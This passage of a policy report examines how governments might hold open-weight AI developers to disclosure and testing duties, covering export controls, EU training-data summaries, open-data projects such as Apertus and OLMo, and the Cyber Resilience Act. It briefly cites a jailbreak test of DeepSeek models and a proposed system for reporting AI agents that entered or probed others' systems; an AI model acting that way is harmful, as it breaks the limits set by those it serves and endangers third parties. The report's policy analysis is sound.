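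Testing after release depends on the US testing institute, now called CAISSI, which is in poor shape. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Its assessment of GLM-5.3 did appear in September, so it either stopped publishing recently or still publishes some work. Foreign governments and hospitals cannot see the NSA's classified results, so they gain nothing from those tests.

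The programme's judgements are also hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from AI developers, as outside assessors.

### What China asks of open developers

China issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The first version, published as guidance by a national standards committee in 2024, matched risks with technical and organisational measures and gave separate advice to developers, service providers and users. It warned that flaws in a base model can spread to models built on it, a particular concern for communities that mainly fine-tune existing models. Such guidance carries no fines, so its requests to open developers and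 communities have roughly the legal force of a pledge until a regulator writes them into binding rules. A company that needs the same regulators to approve its chatbot may still take them seriously.

The binding rules mostly concern services. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover companies that offer AI-generated content to the public in China and exclude research that does not reach the public. They clearly apply to DeepSeek's chatbot, but it is much less clear that they apply to a volunteer who uploads weights to ModelScope without running a service.

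Beijing can reach its companies when it wants to. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, relays a report that the Chinese regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic. The reported worry was that Chinese data had leaked abroad, whereas foreign governments are concerned about what the companies' models can do. This suggests that China will enforce disclosure mainly for its own purposes.

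### Foreign developers

The AI Act applies to a provider anywhere in the world that puts a model on the European market, but it is harder to enforce abroad. The Commission can fine a Chinese company, but may struggle to collect if the company has no assets in Europe. An open developer also loses less than a closed one if the EU shuts it out, because it earns nothing when Europeans download its model. The exemption makes enforcement harder still, because a foreign developer of an ordinary open-source model does not have to name anyone in the EU for officials to contact.

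Moonshot and Alibaba do have something to lose, because they sell hosted services and want business customers. MacCarthy would extend this pressure by requiring every model, open or closed, to comply with American safety rules as a condition of access to the US market. He thinks the current exemption gives up an incentive that could bring China into joint work on AI risks. The argument has some force, but American start-ups rely heavily on Chinese open models, and the US government would have to be willing to take those models away.

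### Developers below the thresholds

Lawmakers mostly left small developers out on purpose. Requiring every hobbyist to write a safety framework would create a lot of paperwork and drive away people who pose no danger. But some small companies can build capable models. A start-up that repeated DeepSeek-V3's training run, for example, would stay below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If it used an open-source licence, the EU would require a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but no account of risks. The frontier laws in California and New York would require nothing from it.

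Fixed thresholds also become easier to stay under as training methods improve. If the compute needed for training keeps falling as fast as it has between DeepSeek's recent models, a developer could stay under the EU's threshold in 2027 with a model as capable as one that would have crossed it in 2026. The Commission can lower the threshold or designate a particular model. But officials must know about a model before they can designate it, and if the developer has no duty to notify them, they may learn of it only on release.

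### Copies already downloaded

The Commission's power to order a recall is of little use for a model like Kimi K3. Car recalls work because the maker can usually find the owners and the owners want the repair. Moonshot doesn't know who has copies of K3, and a criminal who has one won't want to return it.

Two kinds of law still apply after someone downloads a model. One is ordinary criminal law, which covers what people do with the model. Trump's order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This may deter some attackers, but prosecution comes after the damage and does little about attackers in countries that won't extradite them.

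The other option is to regulate the companies that store and run models. MacCarthy argues that a ban on a dangerous open model could work through platforms like Hugging Face and cloud companies like Amazon, and would push the model into the parts of the internet where stolen credit cards are sold. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which is much friendlier to open models, also recommends looking to the firms that provide access to them. This approach works best for a very large model like K3, which few people can run on their own hardware. It is much weaker for a small model that fits on a laptop, and data-centre companies abroad could ignore it.

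### Export controls

Export controls have so far reached closed models but not open ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that in January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule restricting the export of certain closed models' weights, but excluded weights that developers had made public. The Trump administration dropped it that May. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it temporarily switched off both models for all customers.

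In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a Lawfare analysis, Khawam (2026) uses the episode to argue that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". The June order had such a chokepoint because Anthropic held the only authorised copies and could cut off access. An identical letter about K3 would have changed nothing for people who had already downloaded it.

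For open models, a government could plausibly restrict access to chips before training, regulate the developer before release, or regulate hosting companies afterwards. Chips are the usual target, but DeepSeek trained V3 on a fairly small cluster. Moonshot reportedly uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba, and the White House has accused Moonshot of acquiring advanced chips illegally. Current controls may slow a determined company down, but they would have to be far tighter to stop it from training a strong open model.

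Rules on publishing models would mainly bind a government's own developers. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access without doing much about foreign risks. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the United States seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese technology companies, and that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, so China could stop those models before release, which the United States cannot do. Chinese controls would presumably serve China's commercial interests first, and other governments would have no say in which models China held back.

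### Trading antitrust protection for tested releases

The leading American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including rivals that copy their models by training on the models' outputs. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposes offering this protection as a reward instead of using a penalty. A company that claimed the protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

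The institute's main aim is to compete with China. It argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and hard to plan around. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. The institute also wants safer models in circulation. It cites a test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for American models.

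For disclosure, the advantage is that an outsider would examine the model before anyone could download it. The EU's fines encourage this only indirectly, and the White House's framework doesn't include it for open models. The companies would also have a reason to cooperate, since they would get something they have asked for.

However, the schedule could undermine the evaluation, because a company that owed the public a new model by a certain date would want it to pass, and evaluators might feel pressure to pass it. The institute accepts that the models must be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, and that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow. The bargain also offers nothing to Moonshot or DeepSeek, which have no use for American antitrust protection, or to a volunteer group that has no competitors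 to cooperate with.

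## What must be disclosed about training data, and what does it cost open-data projects?

The EU requires almost every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, even if the provider gives the model away. Small projects that already publish their data comply best. But they reveal far more than they have to, and any author or photographer can search the data for their own work. This makes these projects easier to sue, at least at first, than a company that keeps its data private.

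### What outsiders can learn from training data

After a model has trained on trillions of tokens, nobody can trace its weights back to the documents that shaped them. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat a passage word for word, which suggests the passage was in its training data, but the model may also have learned from passages it can't repeat.

Some developers train their models not to repeat texts from the training data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe how they trained the Swiss national model with a "Goldfish" objective, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation so that the model doesn't memorize whole passages. This largely stopped Apertus from reproducing texts, even ones it had seen 128 times. The method protects authors, but if a secretive company used it, outsiders would lose one of their few ways of finding out what was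 in the data.

A safety researcher with access to the data itself could check whether the developer had really filtered out documents on making a virus more dangerous. They could also look for contamination, where a test's questions or answers were in the training data. CAISI keeps one of its software tests private to avoid this. Privacy regulators would look for personal data such as medical details, and authors would look for their books.

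Even a complete list of training documents doesn't show how the developer chose them. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, and that nobody outside the companies knows how the crawlers select pages. Earlier research suggests that crawlers' selection methods can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. To examine these choices, outsiders need both the data and the code used to collect and filter it.

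### The dispute over the open-source definition

The Open Source Initiative requires developers of open-source AI to describe their training data in detail, but not always to publish it. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* compares this to a recipe that lists every ingredient, where the cook bought it and how to prepare the dish. The rule came out of a public drafting process in which reviewers ranked the datasets below the code for training and data processing.

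The initiative mainly argues that some data can't legally be shared. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patients' records but not to publish them, and many communities restrict the sharing of Indigenous knowledge. If open-source AI required full publication of training data, no model in these fields could qualify. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla, quoted in The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024), also defended the rule as stricter than what many supposedly open-source developers do now.

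Critics reply that a description is no substitute for the data. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, one of them, Zaitsev, objects that developers may rely on data that others have to pay for or can't get at all. Sam transcribed all 18 of the initiative's public meetings on the definition to argue, in *The Missing Third Leg* on its forum, that the process had excluded training data by design. The security expert Bruce Schneier is also a critic, but in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) he concedes that the initiative has a point about medical data, and suggests that partially open models need their own definition.

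For safety purposes, the critics have the better case. Few people would ever use the recipe to rebuild a large model, because training one takes so much computation. By the usual formula, Apertus's larger version, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 60 years on a server with eight H100s. Outsiders could more realistically search the data for test questions or dangerous material, but they would need the data itself, not just a description. Still, the initiative is right that a strict rule would prevent medical models from qualifying, however open their developers were about everything else.

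### What the EU requires

Providers in the EU, including open-source ones, must fill in a standard form, which the European Commission published with guidance in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

| Kind of data | What the provider must publish | What it can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| All data together | Types of content, languages, latest collection date and approximate size | The exact mix of sources |
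| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, and a general description of the rest | Individual works |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | What it licensed and from whom |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Pages it scraped from the web | Names and behaviour of crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the biggest source domains | Smaller domains and individual pages |
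| Data from its users | Whether it used any, and which services it came from | The data itself |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it | How much it used |
| Anything else, such as scanned books | A description in words | Individual works |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Details of its internal methods |

The size ranges are broad. A provider can report its text as under 1 billion tokens, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. For scraped pages, the provider lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

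The form mainly serves people whose rights are at stake, such as authors, and gives safety researchers little useful information. The section on illegal content covers material such as child abuse images, terrorist material and pirated works. A scientific paper on how a virus spreads is legal, so a provider doesn't have to mention it. The form also doesn't cover whether test questions ended up in the training data.

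The row on AI-generated data could be more useful to governments. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs, as the US president's science adviser alleged, it would have to name Claude in its summary. A false answer could bring a fine, but officials would need other evidence to know it was false.

The form also requires more detail about public data than about data that a company has bought. A volunteer project that trains on public datasets must name the large ones, while a company that pays publishers for an archive only has to tick a few boxes. As a result, the developers with the least money for lawyers have to disclose the most detail. The Commission justifies this difference by saying that the publishers already know about the deal and that companies need to protect trade secrets.

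### Who has published a summary

The duty to publish a summary of training content began in August 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found five, including one from Microsoft that may not have been intended as a summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They assessed each summary on up to 242 points, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%.

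*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, argues that if small open-source teams can fill in the form, rich companies can too. That is a fair point about effort, but a company with something to hide from copyright holders also has a reason to delay, which a team using only permitted data does not.

High grades also don't always mean that a developer revealed much. The Israeli company Bria AI got 87% and 95%, partly because it trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little. Bielik, a Polish community model, lost marks because its developers referred readers to research papers instead of listing the datasets on the form. Open projects therefore have some extra paperwork even when the information is already public.

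Enforcement seems to have greatly increased the number of published training-data summaries. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 by 7 August 2026, just after the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. According to the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the number had reached 80 by early December. Some of the growth comes from companies releasing more models, but DeepSeek, which has not signed the Seoul pledge, has now published a summary for its V4 series. In early August, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

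The quality of the summaries is less encouraging. DeepSeek's got a D+ on both measures, and most of the big American companies got a C or C+ for transparency. The best grades went to three European open projects, Pleias, Apertus and OpenLLM France. The lab also listed 46 models without a summary, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and IBM's Granite 4.2, even though IBM had the highest score ever in the transparency index.

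The summaries leave out details that people would need to act on them. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most providers named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but not which of its many versions they had used. Without the version, a newspaper can't check whether its articles were in the data.

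California has a similar law, in force since January 2026. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" on twelve subjects, including who owns the data, whether it contains personal information and whether any of it is under copyright, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*. The law covers companies that fine-tune a model as well as those that train one from scratch. Orr describes the first disclosures as vague, and notes that OpenAI doesn't explicitly tell copyright holders in its disclosure whether it used their work. xAI is challenging the law as a forced disclosure of trade secrets. An appeals court heard from the company in November and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

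### Three projects that publish their data

Ai2, EleutherAI and the Swiss consortium behind Apertus all go far beyond these laws, but they chose their data by different rules.

| | OLMo 3 | Common Pile | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by | Ai2, a US non-profit | EleutherAI and partners | Swiss universities and a public computing centre |
| Data | Mostly public web pages, scientific papers and code | Only public-domain and openly licensed text | Public web data, minus sites that object |
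| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | About 6 trillion | Up to 2 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Estimated operations | 1 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^24 |

Ai2 released OLMo 3 in November 2025 with its data, its code and versions of the model from different stages of training. Its OLMoTrace tool finds phrases in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, which makes it much easier to tell whether the model solved a problem or repeated a memorized answer. Ai2 reported that the 32-billion-parameter version came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens.

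The Common Pile, released in June 2025, contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, such as old books, government documents and openly licensed code. It took about two years to assemble. Much of the work was checking licences, because people often put an open licence on material that isn't theirs. To avoid this problem with video transcripts, the team picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. The models they trained on the collection performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, from 2023. Training each one took just under 10^23 operations, the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model, so the team probably wouldn't need to file a summary.

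The Apertus team used web data but excluded sites that had used a robots.txt file to ask AI crawlers to stay away. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the requests in force in January 2025 to pages that others had collected years earlier, before most site owners had thought about AI. They also filtered out personal information and toxic text. The remaining data covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. Anyone can rebuild the dataset with the team's published scripts.

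The Swiss model Apertus, trained on up to 4,096 chips on a public supercomputer, is useful but not near the frontier. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads, and the canton of Ticino has decided to translate administrative documents with it. But a specialist at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The 70-billion-parameter version was also well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, attributes part of the gap to data that an open project is unlikely to use.

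Lost data can't fully explain why some open-data models lag. The K2-Horizon team in Abu Dhabi also published its training data, and its largest model did about as well as leading open-weight models on coding. Apertus didn't lack computing power, since training it took nearly twice as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek's design gets more out of each operation, and companies spend heavily on the later stages of training. Limits on what data a project may use probably weaken a model more than publishing the data does. The Common Pile has the strictest limits, and its models are the furthest behind.

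### What publication has cost

EleutherAI has direct experience of the legal risk. In 2020 it published the Pile, a large dataset that included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. In October 2023, a group of authors including former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee sued EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg. They later dropped EleutherAI from the case. Also in 2023, a Danish anti-piracy group got Books3 removed from the site that hosted it.

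Meta had a similar experience. Its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model named Books3 as a source, and authors quoted the paper when they sued Meta that July. Later that month, Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The lawsuit may not have caused the change, since competition is another reason for secrecy. But Orr also holds that copyright cases have encouraged companies to hide their data. When the Common Pile came out, EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, complained that the lawsuits had made companies much less transparent without really changing where they got their data.

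Keeping training data secret only partly protects a company. Authors who sued Anthropic learned through the court case that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Reddit sued Anthropic the same year for allegedly scraping users' comments. In both cases, the plaintiffs needed enough evidence to begin and enough money to continue. A plaintiff can find evidence against an open-data project by searching its data, and even a weak claim could ruin a volunteer group that can't afford a lawyer.

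The German non-profit LAION ran into other dangers of publication. Its LAION-5B dataset consists of links to almost six billion captioned web images. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University found more than 1,000 links to images of child sexual abuse in it. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version the following August, with 2,236 links removed. Human Rights Watch meanwhile found links to identifiable photos of 170 Brazilian children, some of which their families had posted for only a few people to see.

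LAION made the images easier to find by publishing such links, and it could not recall copies of the list. But the researchers found the images only because LAION had published its data. A company that scraped the same websites might have the same images, and no outsider could check. The AI Accountability Lab notes that xAI's summary for Grok doesn't mention any measures for removing child abuse material.

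This problem is harder with dangerous science. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons before training their models. If a project published everything it had removed, it would give attackers a reading list. It could instead publish the filter and the number of documents removed, but outsiders would have to trust that the filter had worked.

### Possible remedies

European law already protects some research datasets. Research organisations may copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, and others may do so unless the owner has objected. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025.

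This protection may not extend to projects that publish text datasets. LAION published links to pictures, while a text dataset usually contains the texts themselves, and the research exception allows copying for analysis but not republication. The wider exception for text and data mining was still before the EU's highest court in July 2026, when the European Commission reported in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that a review of the copyright rules was also in preparation. The same document describes a nearly finished study of a central register of opt-outs, which would recognise works by a digital fingerprint. A register could save small projects a lot of work, because they could check a whole dataset against it instead of reading every site's robots.txt file.

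Lawmakers could go further and shield non-profit projects from damages if they publish their sources and remove material on request. This would remove much of the advantage of secrecy. But authors could reasonably object that a pirated book does them the same harm whether a company or a charity distributes it. A narrower shield could cover lists of sources and search tools but not full copies of protected works. OLMoTrace, for example, lets people check a model's answers against its training data without downloading all of it.

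A data trust suits material that should never be public. As Garrido-Merchán describes it, people pool their data under a trustee who must act in their interests. A trust for hospital records could let approved researchers train or inspect a model while the records stayed on the trust's computers. This would meet part of the objection to the Open Source Initiative's definition, because someone independent could check data that the developer can't share. A trust for 15 trillion tokens of web text would be much harder to run, because the text's millions of authors don't know each other or agree about AI.

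Developers could also disclose their data confidentially to a regulator. The technical documentation the AI Act requires already covers where the data came from and how the provider selected it, but ordinary open-source models are exempt. Confidential disclosure is the best way to handle hazardous documents and commercial contracts. But everyone else has to trust the regulator to look properly, and the Commission has said it won't check training data work by work. Foreign governments would learn nothing unless the EU shared what it found.

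## What would it take to include open-source communities?

Governments could include open-source communities by giving duties to whoever controls each release, instead of looking for someone who can sign for everybody. The EU has done something like this for ordinary software. AI models would also need tests that a very small group can afford and a safe way to report a dangerous result, and both are still at an early stage.

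### Who has taken part so far

The Bletchley summit's organisers invited some open-source groups. The official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Mozilla Foundation, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, along with Meta, Mistral and Stability AI. OpenUK, the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Initiative are not on it. The summit therefore included organisations that build and host open models, but not those that maintain open-source definitions, run shared software projects or represent open-source businesses. Half of the 40 industry organisations had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

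Mozilla attended the UK's AI Safety Summit but was unhappy with the arrangements. Before the summit, nen.press reported, it signed a letter organised by British unions and campaigners complaining that a few corporations were trying to shape the rules. Amanda Brock of OpenUK had called for a broader range of stakeholders and argued that progress in AI needed open innovation and collaboration. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* judged that this argument had not won at the summit. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired a discussion on unpredictable advances, doubted that developers could keep releasing ever larger models openly, but China's vice-minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for AI to be available to the public on open-source terms.

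No open-source foundation signed the companies' pledge at Seoul. Linda Griffin, Mozilla's head of global policy, told Computer Weekly that governments had treated open source as a security risk in 2023, that opinion began to shift at the Paris summit, and that the New Delhi summit brought "undeniable recognition" of its role. Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit* also reports that the UK's AI minister endorsed OpenUK's work in a film shown at a British event there. Mozilla ran a panel on competition and asked for stronger enforcement to stop a few companies from controlling model hosting and the computing power behind it.

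Brock was pleased that leaders now saw the value of open source, but found "a lack of understanding of what exactly it is and how it works". The New Delhi Declaration gives some support to that complaint. As quoted in Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*, it recommends open-source AI applications "where appropriate" as a way to spread useful tools. But it gives the people who make open models no part in deciding what they should disclose.

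### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation made a joint request in July 2026, when they became founding members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia launched the alliance while the White House was considering limits on Chinese open models, according to Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI*. Three days earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies had signed a letter supporting open weights. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

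The founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and to avoid blanket restrictions. It also asks companies and governments to fund shared test data, evaluation tools and attack simulators. In *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), the Linux Foundation similarly says it joined to encourage open tools for securing AI systems.

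By early August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Nearly all are companies, and many sell security products or cloud services. EleutherAI, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation are among the few exceptions. The founding statement does not list Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Ai2 or OpenUK as partners. The alliance therefore represents businesses that use, host or protect open models much better than it represents the people who make them.

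Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips that run open models. That doesn't discredit its request for shared testing tools, which would benefit small developers if someone paid for them. The Open Secure AI Alliance is now a Linux Foundation project, and its *AI security has to be built in the open* invites researchers and governments, as well as companies, to join.

### Nobody can sign for a community

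A company's signature is useful because an executive can tell staff to run a test, pay for it and answer a government's questions afterwards. An open-source community usually has nobody with that authority. People join and leave as they like, some use pseudonyms, and one volunteer can't order another to write a risk report.

Organisations within the community can make promises about their own work. EleutherAI could agree to test the models it trains, but it can't make promises for strangers who fine-tune them. Hugging Face could agree to pass on warnings about files it stores, but it can't promise that its millions of users will test their models.

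An agreement could avoid this problem by focusing on who controls a given release. Somebody decides when a model is ready and has the password to the account that uploads it. That person or group may not represent anyone else, but they can still delay the upload, describe what they changed and answer questions. EU lawmakers reached a similar solution for software after a year of argument with open-source foundations.

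### How the foundations changed the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. When the draft appeared in autumn 2022, open-source foundations feared it would treat volunteers like manufacturers. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Good News on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), most open-source projects would have had to meet unrealistic rules on development and maintenance. Their releases would also have needed the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, and critical projects such as operating systems would have needed outside audits.

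In April 2023 a dozen organisations, including the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe and the Open Source Initiative, warned of a "chilling effect" on open-source development. Their *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (Harris, 2023) pointed out that open-source software made up more than 70% of the software in digital products in Europe, yet its makers had no established relationship with the lawmakers. The organisations asked to be consulted during the negotiations and to have a permanent way to discuss later laws, and they offered to send a delegation.

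Besides the letter, the work included regular meetings coordinated by OpenForum Europe and trips to explain the problems to officials in person, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The European regulators listened to the Open Source communities!* The initiative had recommended that lawmakers exclude all activity before the software is deployed commercially. Lawmakers accepted this in the December 2023 political agreement and created a new legal category, the "open-source software steward".

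A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use, and plays a main role in keeping it going. The final text, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), gives certain foundations as an example. Individuals can't be stewards. The duties are fairly light, as the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* shows. A steward must:

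- keep a documented policy on secure development and on how developers handle and share vulnerabilities
- cooperate with the authorities and give them that policy if they have good reason to ask
- report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, as far as it takes part in the development
- report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for developers, and tell users about them

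Manufacturers face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. Stewards face none.

The European Commission explained in July 2026 how it would divide responsibility. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the responsible person is whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases. The result is roughly this:

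| Role | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Contributor who doesn't control releases | No duties |
| Individual who publishes free software without making money from it | Outside the Act |
| Foundation that sustains software for commercial use | Steward's duties, no fines |
| Company that sells the software | Manufacturer's full duties |
| Site that only stores the files | Not a distributor on that ground alone |

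A volunteer who accepts donations does not become a manufacturer, even if the donations exceed the costs, but may become one if the donations are effectively a price for access.

This is a good precedent for Brock's argument that people who work in the open can improve the rules. The foundations knew which duties volunteers could carry out, and officials changed the text after listening to them. The foundations are still helping to work out the details. NLnet Labs' *Tracking CRA implementation for Free and Open Source Software and its Stewards* describes joint work on the steward role at the Eclipse Foundation, and OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* gives practical instructions for meeting the duties.

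There are two reasons for caution. The Open Source Initiative warned that the 2023 effort "is not sustainable", even though the organisations involved were established and had staff. The steward rules also do not apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows whether a duty without fines will change what foundations do.

### Why AI models are harder

The Cyber Resilience Act can spare volunteers because their software usually reaches the public through a company's product. A manufacturer that builds a free component into a router, for example, must check the component and take responsibility for the router. But an attacker who downloads model weights can run them directly, without any company having to approve them first.

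The owner of a router with a security flaw is hurt by the flaw and has a reason to install a fix, whereas someone who uses an AI model to hack others has every reason to keep the dangerous version. The steward's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities would therefore start too late for an AI model, because a useful report has to reach a government before the model is published.

Whether a model is sold is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Lawmakers excluded non-commercial software mainly to protect volunteers and charities, but a model that can break into a hospital's network is equally dangerous if its maker gives it away. Someone also has to test a model to find its dangerous abilities, because nobody can find them by reading its weights the way programmers can read source code and correct a faulty line.

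Three parts of the Act do carry over: the rule about who controls a release, the exemption from fines and the protection for people who report problems. Orrick notes that the Commission may issue separate guidance on how the Act fits with the AI Act. That guidance would be a natural place to settle a foundation's obligations for a model it supports.

### Seats in drafting

Governments could begin by inviting open-source developers while the text of an agreement can still be changed. A reasonable group would include an open-data project such as Ai2, a hosting platform, a foundation and some people who mainly publish derivative models. Those publishers are the easiest to overlook because they have no offices, but they know what a fine-tuner can realistically report.

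Governments should also pay volunteers for their time and travel. Nvidia can assign a lawyer to a consultation for months, while a volunteer has to take a day off work to take part. If both have to cover their own expenses, the companies will write most of the text.

### Duties that depend on capability and role

Tse and colleagues have already proposed that developers test more thoroughly as a model's abilities increase. An agreement could combine that idea with the Cyber Resilience Act's division by role. One possible version is:

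| Role | Ordinary model | Model that may have a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| First developer | Publish test results and a model card | Test modified versions and give a government access before release |
| Maker of a derivative | Name the parent model and describe the change | Run a short shared test and report a large increase before publishing |
| Hosting platform | Record the parent model | Pass on warnings and hold back a file during a review |
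| Contributor without control of the release | Nothing | Nothing, but may report a concern |

The hardest task is distinguishing ordinary derivatives from those that need attention. The EU's AI Act does this by computation, using its one-third rule for people who modify a model. The Cyber Resilience Act has a better test for this purpose. Someone who changes a product becomes its manufacturer if the change raises the security risk or alters the intended purpose in a way the first maker had not foreseen. The new duties cover only the changed part, unless the change affects the security of the whole product.

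A similar rule for AI would require people to report a model if its hacking or biology scores rose sharply, regardless of how long they trained it. Someone who used very little computation to make Qwen much better at hacking would have to report it, but someone who taught it legal vocabulary would not. Nobody knows the scores without running a test, so the rule would work only if the test were quick and nearly free.

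### A protected way to report

A developer who finds a dangerous ability may not know whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by companies, security bodies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Researchers had repeatedly brought the team flaws that affected several companies, and often had to fill in a separate form for each company.

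Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a form with six required fields that can send one report to several recipients. The partners include Hugging Face and two American security bodies, CERT and MITRE. The form also accepts reports of hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm but haven't yet, so it could be used to report a newly discovered ability. None of the named partners is a government testing institute, so a government would have to join or receive reports from someone who has joined.

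Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance are drafting a different system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's confidential aviation reporting system, which collects accounts of accidents and near misses so the whole industry can learn from them. Members would send a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

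SAFE would be less useful for a small developer with a worrying test result. It mainly covers AI agents that have entered or probed someone else's systems, along with certain near misses, so it may not cover an ability found in a sealed test. Governments would be only "non-controlling observers". Axios notes that the draft has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect people who disclose something that might be used against them. A volunteer probably won't accept that risk, though a security company may do so for the sake of its reputation.

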